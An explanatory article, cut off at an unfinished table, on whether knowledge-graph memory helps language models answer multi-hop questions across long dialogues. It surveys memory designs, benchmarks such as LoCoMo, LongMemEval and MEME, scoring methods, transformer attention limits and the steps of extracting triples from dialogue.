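# Do knowledge graphs help language models connect facts scattered across long dialogues?

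## What are a flat token history and a structured fact store?

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. The model's context window is the number of tokens it can take in at once. A chat assistant built on a language model retains nothing the user told it between conversations unless another program saves the material and puts it back into the context window. The assistant's developers therefore have to choose how to store past conversations.

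A flat token history is the dialogue given to the model as one sequence of tokens, with the turns in order and no explicit links between them. A structured fact store is a memory outside the model that holds facts as separate records with explicit fields and links. The most structured kind is a knowledge graph, which stores each fact as a triple (some papers write "triplet") of subject, relation and object. Subjects and objects are the graph's nodes, and relations are the labelled edges between them.

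Researchers disagree about whether the graph is worth building. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Memory Need Graphs?* that some papers report gains from graphs, while others report equal or better results without them. The papers also use different datasets, models and settings, so it is hard to tell what caused the conflicting results.

We will use one invented example throughout. A user talks with an assistant over 26 sessions, where a session is one sitting. Most of the talk is about other things, but four sentences are about the user's sister.

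| Session | In the flat token history | As a triple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "Mara is my sister." | (Mara, sister of, user) |
| 9 | "Mara has started at the Halden clinic." | (Mara, works at, Halden clinic) |
| 20 | "The Halden clinic shuts for the summer on 3 July." | (Halden clinic, shuts for summer on, 3 July) |
| 26 | "Mara has moved to Bergen General." | (Mara, works at, Bergen General) |

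After session 20 the user asks, "From when is my sister off work?" The answer is 3 July, but it isn't stated in any one place. This is a multi-hop question, meaning that answering it takes two or more facts joined through something they share. This one takes three, joined through Mara and then the clinic. It also takes the everyday assumption that staff are off when their clinic shuts, which neither column records. In the text, the sentence with the date mentions neither Mara nor a sister. The graph stores the three facts as edges from the user to Mara, from Mara to the clinic and from the clinic to the date.

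The user asks again after session 26. The right answer now is that the dialogue doesn't contain this information. The Halden date is still correct for the clinic, but Mara no longer works there, and no one has mentioned Bergen General's holidays. A graph doesn't make this easier by itself. Mara's node now has two "works at" edges, and unless the system marks the older one as ended, it can still follow that edge to 3 July.

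### The forms in between

Most working systems fall between the two columns of that table. An index of raw turns is the closest to a flat history. The system cuts the dialogue into pieces, without rewriting them, and fetches a few for each question. A piece may be a single turn, a round (one user message and its reply) or a whole session. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of text and adds what it finds to the model's prompt.

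The search can go by shared words, but more often it goes by embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory*, write for a question q and a stored memory m as

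sim(q, m) = (e_q · e_m) / (‖e_q‖ ‖e_m‖)

Here e_q and e_m are the two embeddings. The numerator multiplies them number by number and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of their lengths, and dividing by it means only their directions affect the result. With toy embeddings of two numbers each (real ones have hundreds or thousands), (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0.

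Flat search scores each stored item separately against the question in this way and takes the top few. Mara's case shows the weakness. The sentence about the summer closure is scored only on its own words, so the fact from session 9 that Mara works at the Halden clinic can't raise its score.

Summaries are a step further from the raw text, with a model condensing each session or topic. Lists of facts are a step beyond summaries. An extractor, the model that reads dialogue turns and writes facts into the store, reduces the conversation to short statements such as "Mara works at the Halden clinic". Mem0, a widely used memory system, calls a model after every turn to extract and update facts, according to *LycheeMemory V2* (2026). These statements take little space to store and little compute to read, but searching the list can't recover a detail that the extractor left out.

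The A-Mem system links notes to one another and gives each one keywords, tags and a summary. When Hu and colleagues built a graph on A-Mem's pattern, they retrieved the five most similar notes for each new one and had a language model decide which to link. Such a link records only that two notes are related, while a relation like "works at" also specifies how.

Full knowledge graphs, such as Mem0-G (the graph version of Mem0) and Zep, have labelled relations. According to Sheng and colleagues, Zep also stores the period during which each fact holds. These graphs depend on entity alignment, which means deciding that two mentions refer to the same person or thing and merging their nodes. If "my sister" and "Mara" end up as separate nodes, the path to 3 July breaks at its first step.

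Many designs don't fit neatly on this scale. *LycheeMemory V2* keeps its memories as text records and builds nodes for entities, topics and dates that point to those records. *ContextFact* by Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) stores each fact with the circumstances needed to understand it and links it to the entities it concerns and its source turns. *MEME* (2026) includes another family of systems, in which a language model keeps notes in ordinary text files and edits them itself. Readers can therefore tell very little about what a system stores from the word "graph" in its description.

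### From dialogue to answer

Hu and colleagues divide all these systems into the same four stages, which makes them easier to compare.

Extraction turns the dialogue into units of memory, which can be summaries, statements or triples. Indexing arranges the units in a flat list or a graph and maintains them as the dialogue grows. When session 26 arrives, the system can add the new job, update or delete the old record, or discard the new statement as not worth storing. A system might run both stages at the end of every session.

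When a question comes in, a system with a flat list runs a flat search. A system with a graph usually starts with seed nodes, the nodes matched directly to the question, and continues with expansion, which adds the seed nodes' neighbours to the candidates. Expansion often stops after one edge, which is enough to get from Mara's node to the Halden clinic but not to the date, one edge further on. Because expansion can bring in many candidates, some systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate and reorders them.

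In the answering stage, a language model called the reader receives the retrieved material and answers the question. The system normally serializes material from a graph, which means writing it out as text for the prompt. Less often, it uses a graph encoder, a neural network that turns nodes and edges into vectors by passing information along the edges. The system inserts these vectors, called graph tokens, among the reader's input embeddings as if they were words.

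The distinction between keys and values applies across the stages. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats every memory as a set of key-value pairs. The search compares the question with the key, and the reader receives the value. The two can differ, so a system could match the question to the node "Mara" and then give the reader the full text of sessions 1 and 9. The table below combines systems that Wu and colleagues and Hu and colleagues break down this way.

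| System | Key (searched) | Value (shown to the reader) | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain RAG over the dialogue | round or session | the same text | flat |
| MemoryBank | summary and round | the same text | flat |
| Wu and colleagues' own design | round plus extracted facts | round | flat |
| A-Mem | session text, keywords, tags, summary | the same as the key | graph |
| HippoRAG | entity | round or session | graph |
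| Mem0-G | entity name, triple | triple | graph |
| Zep | entity summary, triple, summary of a group of nodes | the same as the key | layered graph |

HippoRAG and Mem0-G both search a graph, but HippoRAG gives the reader model the speaker's own words, while Mem0-G gives it only triples. If Mem0-G gave a worse answer, the search might have failed or the triples might have held too little detail, and we could not tell which from a single accuracy figure.

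### The benchmarks

Six collections of test questions supply most of the evidence on these systems.

LoCoMo is the oldest and most used of them. In *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) had pairs of simulated people, each with a persona and a timeline of events, talk over many sessions, and human annotators then corrected the conversations. Maharana and colleagues reported averages of 300 turns and 9,000 tokens per conversation in their first version, from February 2024, and 600 turns and 16,000 tokens in the published one. The averages differ because the data release kept only the ten longest of 50 earlier conversations, as adymaharana explained in the project's code repository. Those ten come with 1,986 questions in total.

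Most papers drop LoCoMo's adversarial questions, which are meant to mislead, and use the other 1,540. *AMA* (2026) counts 841 single-hop questions among them, 321 questions about time, 96 open-domain questions that also draw on general knowledge, and 282 multi-hop questions. A graph should help most with multi-hop questions, but these make up less than a fifth of the total, so an overall LoCoMo score mainly reflects the ability to find single facts.

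LongMemEval simulates conversations between a user and an assistant. For each of its 500 questions, Wu and colleagues hid the evidence, which spans up to six sessions, among unrelated chats. The simulated user reveals some facts indirectly, for instance by mentioning a new car while asking about car insurance. Each history is about 115,000 tokens long in the S version, and about 1.5 million tokens across 500 sessions in the M version. The questions cover facts from a single session (stated by the user, stated by the assistant, or implied by a preference), facts spread over several sessions, facts that changed, and the timing of events. Another 30 rest on a false premise, and the system should decline to answer them. A company's blog post, *We audited LoCoMo* by penfieldlabs (2026), argues that an entire S history fits into a modern context window, so the test measures how well models use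 that window more than it measures memory. This objection applies less easily to the M version.

In *Beyond a Million Tokens*, Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) criticize histories pasted together from unrelated chats for a different reason, which is that abrupt topic changes make the relevant part easy to separate from the rest. Their benchmark, BEAM, generates each conversation from one continuous storyline, at lengths from 100,000 to 10 million tokens. Each conversation has two questions for each of ten abilities, including multi-hop reasoning, putting events in order and resolving contradictions. Some papers use only the shortest conversations. For example, *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) tests on 20 dialogues with 400 questions.

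*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2026) presents MemoryAgentBench, which feeds material to the system in chunks, as if over many turns. Much of that material comes from documents and novels rather than dialogue. In FactConsolidation, the most relevant part here, the system reads a fact and later a contradictory version, then answers questions that require one fact or several. It is instructed to trust the later version.

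MEME goes further by testing changes to facts that depend on one another. In a Cascade question, the user has stated a rule and then changed something the rule depends on, and the system has to work out the consequence. An Absence question has the change but no rule for what follows, so the correct answer is "uncertain". Mara's move to Bergen General is an Absence case. It would be a Cascade case if the user had earlier said, "If Mara ever goes to Bergen General, her summer leave will start on 15 July." A system gets credit for either kind only if it also answered correctly before the change. Otherwise, a system that had never stored Mara's job would pass the Absence question by answering "uncertain".

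*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) scores extraction, updating and question answering separately. Its annotators label memory points, which are facts that the system should have stored. Suppose an assistant still answers "3 July" after session 26. Ordinary question answering would show that the date is wrong, but not whether the extractor missed the move, the store kept the old job as current, or the reader failed to use a correct record.

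| Benchmark | Length of material | Questions | What the questions test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoCoMo | 10 conversations, about 16,000 tokens each | 1,986 (1,540 in common use) | single-hop, multi-hop, temporal, open-domain |
| LongMemEval | S: about 115,000 tokens per question; M: about 1.5 million | 500 | extraction, several sessions, updates, time, abstention |
| BEAM | 100 conversations, 100,000 to 10 million tokens | 2,000 | ten abilities |
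| MemoryAgentBench | average contexts of 103,000 to 1.44 million tokens, by dataset | 2,071 | retrieval, learning during use, long-range understanding, selective forgetting |
| MEME | 100 episodes, about 35,000 tokens each | 684 | exact recall, aggregation, tracking, deletion, Cascade, Absence |
| HaluMem | Medium: about 1,500 turns per user; Long: about 2,600 | about 3,500 in each set | extraction, updating, question answering |

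### How researchers score the systems

Evidence recall measures the search alone. It is the share of annotated supporting turns or sessions that the search returns, and "Recall@5" counts only the top five results. After session 20, Mara's question has three supporting turns, in sessions 1, 9 and 20. A search that misses only the turn in session 20 scores two thirds, but the reader lacks the date needed to answer. Average recall can therefore overstate how well a system handles multi-hop questions. The measure also requires a system to identify which turns its results came from, and a store of triples without links back to the dialogue can't do that.

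Many papers also report a full-context baseline, in which the reader receives the entire dialogue without retrieval. Comparing a memory system with this baseline shows whether it improves on rereading everything.

Token F1, the older measure of the answer itself, is based on the words that the system's answer shares with a reference answer. Precision (P) is the shared words as a fraction of the system's answer, recall (R) is the shared words as a fraction of the reference, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R). This recall is different from evidence recall. Suppose the reference is "3 July" and the system answers, "Your sister is off from July 3, when Halden clinic closes." The answer is correct, but only two of its eleven words are in the reference, so P = 2/11, R = 1, and F1 is about 0.31. The wrong answer "3 June" shares one of its two words with the reference and scores 0.5.

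Most recent papers therefore use a judge model, a language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the system's answer and decides whether the system's answer is right. Judges differ in strictness. The LoCoMo judge in *LycheeMemory V2* accepts any phrasing with the same meaning. That paper's LongMemEval judge for changed facts accepts the new answer even if the old one appears beside it. BEAM's judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each point that a good answer should contain.

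Checks on the judges have produced very different results. Wu and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time, and *MEME* reports 98.6% agreement on 144 answers that one of its authors had marked. On LoCoMo, penfieldlabs found that the judge accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers. These figures don't contradict one another, because the judges and the answers were different, and answers written to deceive are a harder test than ordinary mistakes. The penfieldlabs audit also found errors in the reference answers to 99 of LoCoMo's 1,540 questions, or 6.4%. A faulty answer key and a lenient judge could easily produce differences of two or three points between systems on LoCoMo.

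## Why do models miss connections between distant turns when they read the whole dialogue?

Suppose a model has the whole dialogue up to session 20 in its context window and still can't work out when the user's sister is off work. It may have failed to pick out the three relevant sentences among thousands of others. Or it may have found them but failed to connect 3 July to Mara. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Better search can fix the first failure by giving the model only the relevant turns. To fix the second, either the model or the store has to join the facts.

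### What attention has to do

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for every token and updates these vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, tokens exchange information through attention heads. From each token's vector a head computes three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. (These are unrelated to the keys and values of a memory store.) The head compares token i's query with the key of every token j up to that point, and turns the results into weights:

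a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sum runs over all the tokens that token i can attend to. The head then mixes the value vectors in these proportions and adds the result to token i's vector.

Attention weights sum to 1, so irrelevant tokens take weight away from relevant ones. If one token scores 8 higher than every other, it gets 75% of the weight among 1,000 others but only 3% among 100,000. Training can widen this gap in scores, but the gap has to grow with the dialogue for the token to keep the same share.

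The Mara question also needs several lookups in the right order:

1. At the word "sister" in the question, a head can match its query to "my sister" in session 1 and bring back a value that identifies Mara.
2. A head in a later layer can now form a query about Mara's job, match it to session 9 and bring back the Halden clinic.
3. A head in a still later layer can form a query about the clinic, match it to session 20 and bring back 3 July.

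Each step depends on the result of the previous one. Before step 1, the vector at "sister" contains nothing about Mara, so no query computed from it can single out session 9. Step 3 likewise needs the clinic found in step 2.

Transformers can take a shortcut because tokens in the dialogue also attend to earlier tokens. In one layer, the sentence about the summer closure can pick up the fact that Mara works at the clinic, while the sentence about her job picks up the fact that she is the user's sister. In the next layer, the closure sentence can combine the two. By joining pairs, and then pairs of pairs, a transformer can follow a chain of k facts in about log₂ k layers instead of k. But it has to do this before it reaches the question, for every connection that might matter. Tokens also attend only backwards, so if the user had mentioned the closure in session 3, before Mara had the job,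 the closure sentence could not have picked up anything about her.

Trained models seem to take the slower route of hopping in sequence. The three-layer transformer in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) at first guessed uniformly, then switched abruptly to sequential hops, although earlier theory had proposed a more efficient mechanism. The same paper found that three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from 2023 and 2024, failed at two-hop reasoning once the prompt included distracting information. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found a similar sequence for facts that models had learned in training, with the lower layers resolving the first hop and the middle and upper layers the second. If the first hop finishes late, few layers are left for the second.

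### What the proofs rule out

Theorists study this problem as function composition. Let g give each person's workplace and f give each workplace's closing date. The task is to compute f(g(x)) for a person x, when both tables are in the input. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single attention layer can't always do this if

H(d + 1)p < n log n

where H is the number of heads, d the length of the token vectors, p the number of bits per number, and n the number of possible people, workplaces and dates.

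The proof uses three people who exchange messages. Xavier knows the name x, Grace has the table of workplaces, and Faye has the table of closing dates. Xavier can learn Mara's workplace from Grace. But Faye must send her message before she learns which workplace matters, so the message must describe her entire table. There are nⁿ possible tables, and B bits can distinguish only 2ᴮ, so she needs about n log n bits. With fewer, two different tables produce the same message, and Xavier gets some answer wrong. The left-hand side of the inequality is the number of bits the heads can deliver in one layer.

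Everyday dialogues are far too small to reach the bound. With 32 heads, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 16 bits per number, roughly the dimensions of a layer in a 7-billion-parameter model, the left-hand side is 2.1 million. The right-hand side exceeds that only at around 124,000 people and workplaces. The theorem also covers only a single layer, and large models have dozens.

Even one hop can need two layers, though. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) shows that a one-layer model would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer model to find the previous occurrence of the current token and return the token that followed it. The number of layers needed also depends on how the input lays out the facts. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) cites a proof that a compact one-layer transformer can look up a value in a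 table supplied in its context. This is easy if one position holds both halves of an entry. In ordinary text, "Mara" and "Halden clinic" occupy separate positions, so an earlier layer has to combine them.

For longer chains, *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) shows that depth proportional to log k is enough for k hops, which matches the pairwise shortcut. In its experiments, each added layer multiplied the number of hops a model could learn, and doubling the width helped about as much as adding one layer.

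Proving that a transformer of fixed depth must eventually fail is harder. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the message-passing argument to several layers, with one round of messages per layer. However, *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) notes that this kind of bound uses functions with two arguments, and that the question seems to remain open for plain k-hop lookup. The number of layers generally has to increase with k if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a standard conjecture that certain circuits of fixed depth are weaker than circuits whose depth grows slowly with the input.

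The proofs show why hops use up layers, but they are about the worst case, so they don't predict that a modern model will fail on three hops.

They also assume that the model answers in a single pass through its layers. A model that first writes "Mara is the user's sister, and she works at the Halden clinic" gets those words back as input. The next pass can then start from the clinic in its first layer, so a three-hop question becomes three separate lookups. *Hopping Too Late* predicts that written reasoning will be far more effective than hopping inside the network. An experiment in *MEME* gives some idea of the size of the effect. The standard prompt asks only for the value, while a second prompt told GPT-4.1-mini to find the dependency rule, check whether its source had changed and then answer. With the retrieved text unchanged, accuracy on Cascade questions rose from 3% to 34% for one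 embedding-based system. However, the second prompt supplied the method, and the same system's exact recall fell from 95% to 55%. Even with written reasoning, the model still has to find the right sentence in the whole dialogue for each lookup.

### How length and distance affect finding

Early work on the finding problem focused on position. *Lost in the Middle* (2024) found that models did worse when the key information was in the middle of the input, according to *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026). On RULER, a benchmark from the same year as *Lost in the Middle*, most models could effectively use no more than half of their advertised context window. Both results are about older models.

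Later tests suggest that added text lowers accuracy much more on multi-hop questions than on single lookups. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) increased the input from 256 to 2,048 tokens and counted only answers that exactly matched the reference. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 57.5% to 30.5% on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several passages. On SQuAD, where one passage contains the answer, it fell from 63.5% to 57.0%. Each figure is based on 200 questions. Most of the loss on HotpotQA occurred by 1,024 tokens, far below the model's context limit.

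*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) tested much longer inputs. Most frontier models did very well at short and medium lengths on questions that needed one piece of evidence plus everyday knowledge, such as that a vegan avoids fish. At a million tokens, GPT-4.1 still scored 81%. Scores dropped more on questions that needed two pieces of evidence, even for models that did well with one.

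Qin and colleagues measured what else makes a long input difficult. They assembled 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources, with inputs of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, and defined three properties. Scope is the share of the input that counts as evidence. Reasoning depth is the number of steps in the longest chain in which each step needs the one before. Dispersion is the share of irrelevant text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence:

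dispersion = (span − evidence) / (length − evidence)

Suppose the dialogue up to session 20 has 20,000 tokens, and Mara's three sentences take up 40 of them, with 19,000 tokens from the start of the first sentence to the end of the last. The scope is 0.2%, so the evidence is a very small part of the dialogue. The dispersion is 18,960/19,960, or 0.95, so the evidence is spread almost as widely as possible. The depth is at least three.

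The paper tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two open Qwen models, and compared questions at the 25th and 75th percentiles of each property within the same source. Scores at the 75th percentile were 2.1 points lower for scope, 1.7 for length, 1.6 for depth and 1.1 for dispersion. The same increase in length went with a loss of 2.0 points when the evidence was widely dispersed and 1.1 points when it was clustered. The abstract calls the decline on dispersed evidence sharp, which seems too strong when those two losses differ by less than one point. The losses do add up, however. Questions in the top third for both dispersion and depth scored 8 points below average, although 62% of them came from a single source about scientific articles. These are correlations, and most of the material isn't dialogue.

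Models still fail badly on harder tests. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and several open models on inputs of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. Several did well on the easier versions, but every model's performance collapsed as the tasks became harder. *CRiT-QA* (2026) surrounds each correct chain of facts with plausible false chains, one for each hop. GPT-4o's token F1 fell from 53 on two-hop questions to 37 on four-hop questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, scored 45% exact match on two-hop and three-hop questions and 41% on four-hop questions. The number of false chains grew with the number of hops, so these figures combine the difficulty of finding the right facts with the difficulty of connecting them.

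Models have therefore become much better at finding single facts, but have improved less at connecting chains of facts. How much frontier models have improved is uncertain, because none of these tests includes larger recent models such as GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5.

### When the information arrives over many turns

Unlike in a long document, the user in a dialogue also gives information bit by bit, and the model replies in between. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) reports that when Laban and colleagues split fully specified tasks across several turns, performance fell by 39% on average over six generation tasks. These conversations were short, so length can't be the main reason. Models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early and then rely on their own mistakes. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) recovered part of the loss on math problems by removing the assistant's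 earlier replies from the context.

Researchers disagree about what the drop means. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that it happens because models misread what users intend, not because they lack a basic ability. It proposes a second component that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) offers some support. Systems with retrieval still did worse over several turns, and some found the evidence and failed to use it. But at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance, and with some retrieval methods, consolidating the conversation closed the gap completely.

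Newer models also do worse on follow-up questions. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions and their follow-ups, GPT-5 fell from 75.2 points out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2. The follow-ups may be harder questions, so the conversation may not explain all of the drop.

### Scores with the whole dialogue in view

Full-context results on the dialogue benchmarks show how these difficulties combine. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the following scores for LoCoMo, taken from an earlier paper on a memory system called Nemori.

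| LoCoMo questions | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single-hop | 83.0% | 86.9% |
| Multi-hop | 66.8% | 77.2% |
| Temporal | 56.2% | 74.2% |
| Open-domain | 48.6% | 56.6% |
| All | 72.3% | 80.6% |

The Mem0 paper reported nearly the same overall figure for GPT-4o-mini, 72.9%. Both models find multi-hop questions harder than single-hop ones, but the gap is 16 points for the older model and 10 for the newer one.

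LongMemEval's histories are about seven times as long, and GPT-4.1-mini scores only 65.6% on them. It gets 98.2% on facts the assistant stated and 85.7% on facts the user stated, but only 51.1% on questions that span several sessions. It does worst, at 16.7%, on questions that require applying a preference the user once expressed. Those questions need only one session, so the number of hops can't explain the low score. The same model reaches 87.5% overall when it gets retrieved pieces of the raw dialogue instead of the whole history, which suggests that much of the loss comes from failing to find the evidence.

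### Full history against hand-picked evidence

We can separate the two failures more directly by giving the same reader the full history and then only the relevant sessions. Bao and colleagues' results on MEME allow this comparison. In the hand-picked condition, they used the benchmark's annotations to select every supporting session up to the time of the question, and kept the sessions in order.

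| MEME task | GPT-4o-mini, full history | GPT-4o-mini, hand-picked | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, full history | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hand-picked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact recall | 93.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| Aggregation | 10.0% | 47.0% | 59.0% | 63.0% |
| Tracking | 44.0% | 81.0% | 88.0% | 92.0% |
| Deletion | 16.0% | 39.0% | 63.0% | 86.0% |
| Cascade | 3.7% | 1.8% | 48.2% | 82.3% |
| Absence | 9.2% | 36.2% | 23.9% | 91.5% |
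| Overall | 29.3% | 50.5% | 63.2% | 85.5% |

Exact recall barely changes when the models read only the hand-picked sessions instead of the whole dialogue, so both can find a single fact in about 35,000 tokens. On Cascade questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gains 34 points from the hand-picked sessions, which means it can usually work out the consequence of a change once the irrelevant sessions are gone. GPT-4o-mini stays below 4% either way, so even perfect retrieval would not solve the problem for that model with this prompt.

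In the hand-picked condition, Bao and colleagues gave the readers a special instruction for Absence questions, about whether a dependent fact was still valid. This probably accounts for some of the improvement on that task. Without Absence, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average rises from 71.0% to 84.5%, a gain of 13 points instead of 22. GPT-4o-mini failed on Cascade questions here but reached 34% in another test, where the researchers used the answer key to choose the evidence and told the model the question type and how changes worked. It seems to need help with the reasoning as well as the right evidence.

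*MEME* makes a similar comparison, but with bare facts in place of whole sessions. On Cascade questions, GPT-4.1-mini went from 3% with the full transcript to 74% with the facts alone, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 went from 5% to 84%. Opus 4.7 scored 93% with the facts alone. These gains are larger than DeepSeek-V4-Flash's, perhaps because the models had no surrounding conversation to search. A store containing exactly the right facts could therefore help a great deal, but the researchers took these facts from the answer key instead of having an extractor find them.

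Even then, readers can miss a connection that the dialogue never states. When Mara moves to Bergen General, no one says that her summer leave depends on where she works. On a subset of 20 episodes, MEME removed the explicit warning that one fact would change with another, and again gave the readers only the relevant facts. Sonnet 4.6 fell from 64% to 20% on Absence questions, and GPT-4.1-mini from 37% to 4%. Their Cascade scores hardly changed. Without the warning, readers often kept giving the old value.

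### What a flat sequence keeps

A flat history has advantages too. The order of the turns shows that Mara's job at Bergen General came after the one at the Halden clinic, even if no one recorded a date. The wording shows how certain the user was, and the nearby turns show what "there" or "the new place" referred to. If the user had said in session 9 that Mara would be at the clinic "probably just until the spring", a triple with the relation "works at" could not record that detail. The full history also lets the reader decide what is relevant after seeing the question, whereas an extractor has to decide beforehand.

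In their MemoryAgentBench paper, Hu and colleagues describe memory as a compressed version of the past that leaves out irrelevant details and often adds new inferences. How much compression helps depends on guessing correctly which details will turn out to be irrelevant. But keeping every turn in the context window is possible only until the window is full, when the oldest turns have to be dropped.

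Below that limit, how well the full history works depends heavily on the model reading it. On MEME, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 63.2% with the full history, well above the 44.7% it scores with the best memory system that Bao and colleagues tested. GPT-4o-mini does worse with the full history (29.3%) than with the best system (39.3%). A weaker model benefits from having less to read, even when the selection is imperfect, while a stronger one loses more from what the selection leaves out.

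## How is a dialogue turned into a graph of facts, and what is lost?

A typical system turns a dialogue into a graph in six steps, though it may do several in a single call to a language model. A mistake at any step can make a later answer wrong.

Suppose that Mara's news in session 9 came out over several turns. The user says, "Mara has a new job." The assistant asks where, and the user replies, "The Halden clinic. She started on Monday." The table shows one possible error at each step.

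| Step | Possible error | Effect on the later answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut the dialogue into windows | "Mara has a new job" and "The Halden clinic" fall into different windows. | No triple connects Mara to the clinic, so the chain stops at Mara. |
| Resolve pronouns and speakers | The system takes "my sister" in session 1 to mean the assistant's sister. | A search for the user's sister finds nobody. |
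| Extract triples | The extractor skips the summer closure because it isn't about the user. | The chain reaches the clinic, but there is no date. |
| Normalise relations | The system stores session 26 as "moved to" instead of "works at". | The Halden clinic still looks like Mara's only employer, and the system answers 3 July. |
| Align entities | The Mara of session 1 and the Mara of session 9 get separate nodes. | The user's sister has no job in the graph, and the chain breaks. |
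| Attach the source turn and date | The system dates both jobs by the day it processed the dialogue. | After session 26, the system can't tell which job is the current one. |

### How systems carry out the steps

The window of text given to the extractor can be as small as one turn or as large as the whole dialogue. A small window may leave out the turn that explains who "she" is or where "there" is, while a large one contains more facts for the extractor to overlook. *G-Long* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) extracts triples from each utterance. *MemORAI* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) first uses a language model to divide the conversation into topics. Without this step, evidence recall for the top ten turns fell from 92% to 24% on LongMemEval and from 65% to 28% on LoCoMo. Removing any other part tested reduced recall much less.

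*AgenticAI-DialogGen* (Perera, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) first uses a language model to replace "I" and "you" with labels for the two speakers, then gives the extractor the entire four-session conversation so that it can connect facts across turns. The labels make clear whose sister "my sister" is, but "she" and "there" can still depend on something said much earlier.

In *MemReader*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an extractor that can delay deciding what to store. At each turn it can write a fact, search older memories to find out what a reference means, hold an incomplete fact in a buffer, or ignore the turn. For example, it could hold "Mara has a new job" until the user names the clinic. A system without this option may store something useless, such as (The person, dislikes, the past), a triple that Choi and colleagues show from their own store. The triple doesn't identify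 the person, so it can't be used to connect other facts.

The extractor also selects what to keep. In MemORAI, a filter picks out messages that reveal something about the user, such as a job, a preference or a pet, and the system keeps only a short summary of the rest. The sentence about the summer closure doesn't mention the user or anyone the user knows, so a filter like this could easily drop it. On average, though, the filter helped the search. When Pham and colleagues removed it, evidence recall for the top ten turns fell from 92% to 74% on LongMemEval and from 65% to 57% on LoCoMo.

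By contrast, *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) found that less selective extraction better preserved the context needed for later answers, even when stricter selection was slightly better for retrieving individual facts. Both results make sense because a smaller store is easier to search but leaves out more.

Normalising relations means giving "works at", "has started at" and "has a job with" the same label. G-Long's extractor learned its labels from PersonaExt, a dataset that pairs dialogue with triples about the speakers' personal attributes. These labels are consistent, but they may not include a relation for a clinic's summer closure. MemORAI's prompt suggests some relations and lets the extractor create others. One example in the prompt turns two years in Tokyo into (Sam, has lived in Tokyo for, 2 years). Because Tokyo is part of the relation's name, this triple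 doesn't connect to the node for Tokyo.

In ContextFact, Huang and colleagues align entities in two passes. As each session comes in, their system looks for existing entities with similar names and descriptions, and a language model decides whether the new one is the same. This pass can split one person into two or merge two people into one. If the user had both a sister and a colleague named Mara, merging them would give the sister the colleague's job. After the last session, the model rereads the source turns and corrects the groups. The second pass raised accuracy on LoCoMo by only 1.2 points, but more than half of those questions need a single fact, so alignment may matter more for questions that require chains of facts.

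A system can also link similar nodes without merging them. EMem, the system in *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Zhou and Han, 2025), adds an edge between two names or phrases when the cosine similarity of their embeddings passes a threshold. A wrong link does less damage than a wrong merge because both original nodes remain. But "my sister" and "Mara" have little in common as phrases, and only the sentence in session 1 shows that they are the same person.

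The last step records where and when each fact came up. People say "on Monday" or "last week", so the system has to work out the actual date from the session's date. Huang and colleagues found that the extractor sometimes wrote wrong dates when it did this itself. When fixed rules converted the phrases before extraction instead, accuracy on LoCoMo's temporal questions was 3.7 points higher.

Recording which turn each triple came from (its provenance) lets a system check the triple against the dialogue or give the reader the original words. MemORAI gives the reader both the triples and the original turns. Pham and colleagues found that adding triples to the retrieved turns raised accuracy from 52% to 60% on LoCoMo and from 62% to 76% on LongMemEval. They didn't test triples alone in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether triples could replace the turns.

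### What doesn't fit in a triple

A triple holds two things and one relation between them. Any other information in the original sentence is lost unless the system stores it in more triples or extra fields.

| What the user says | Likely triple | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
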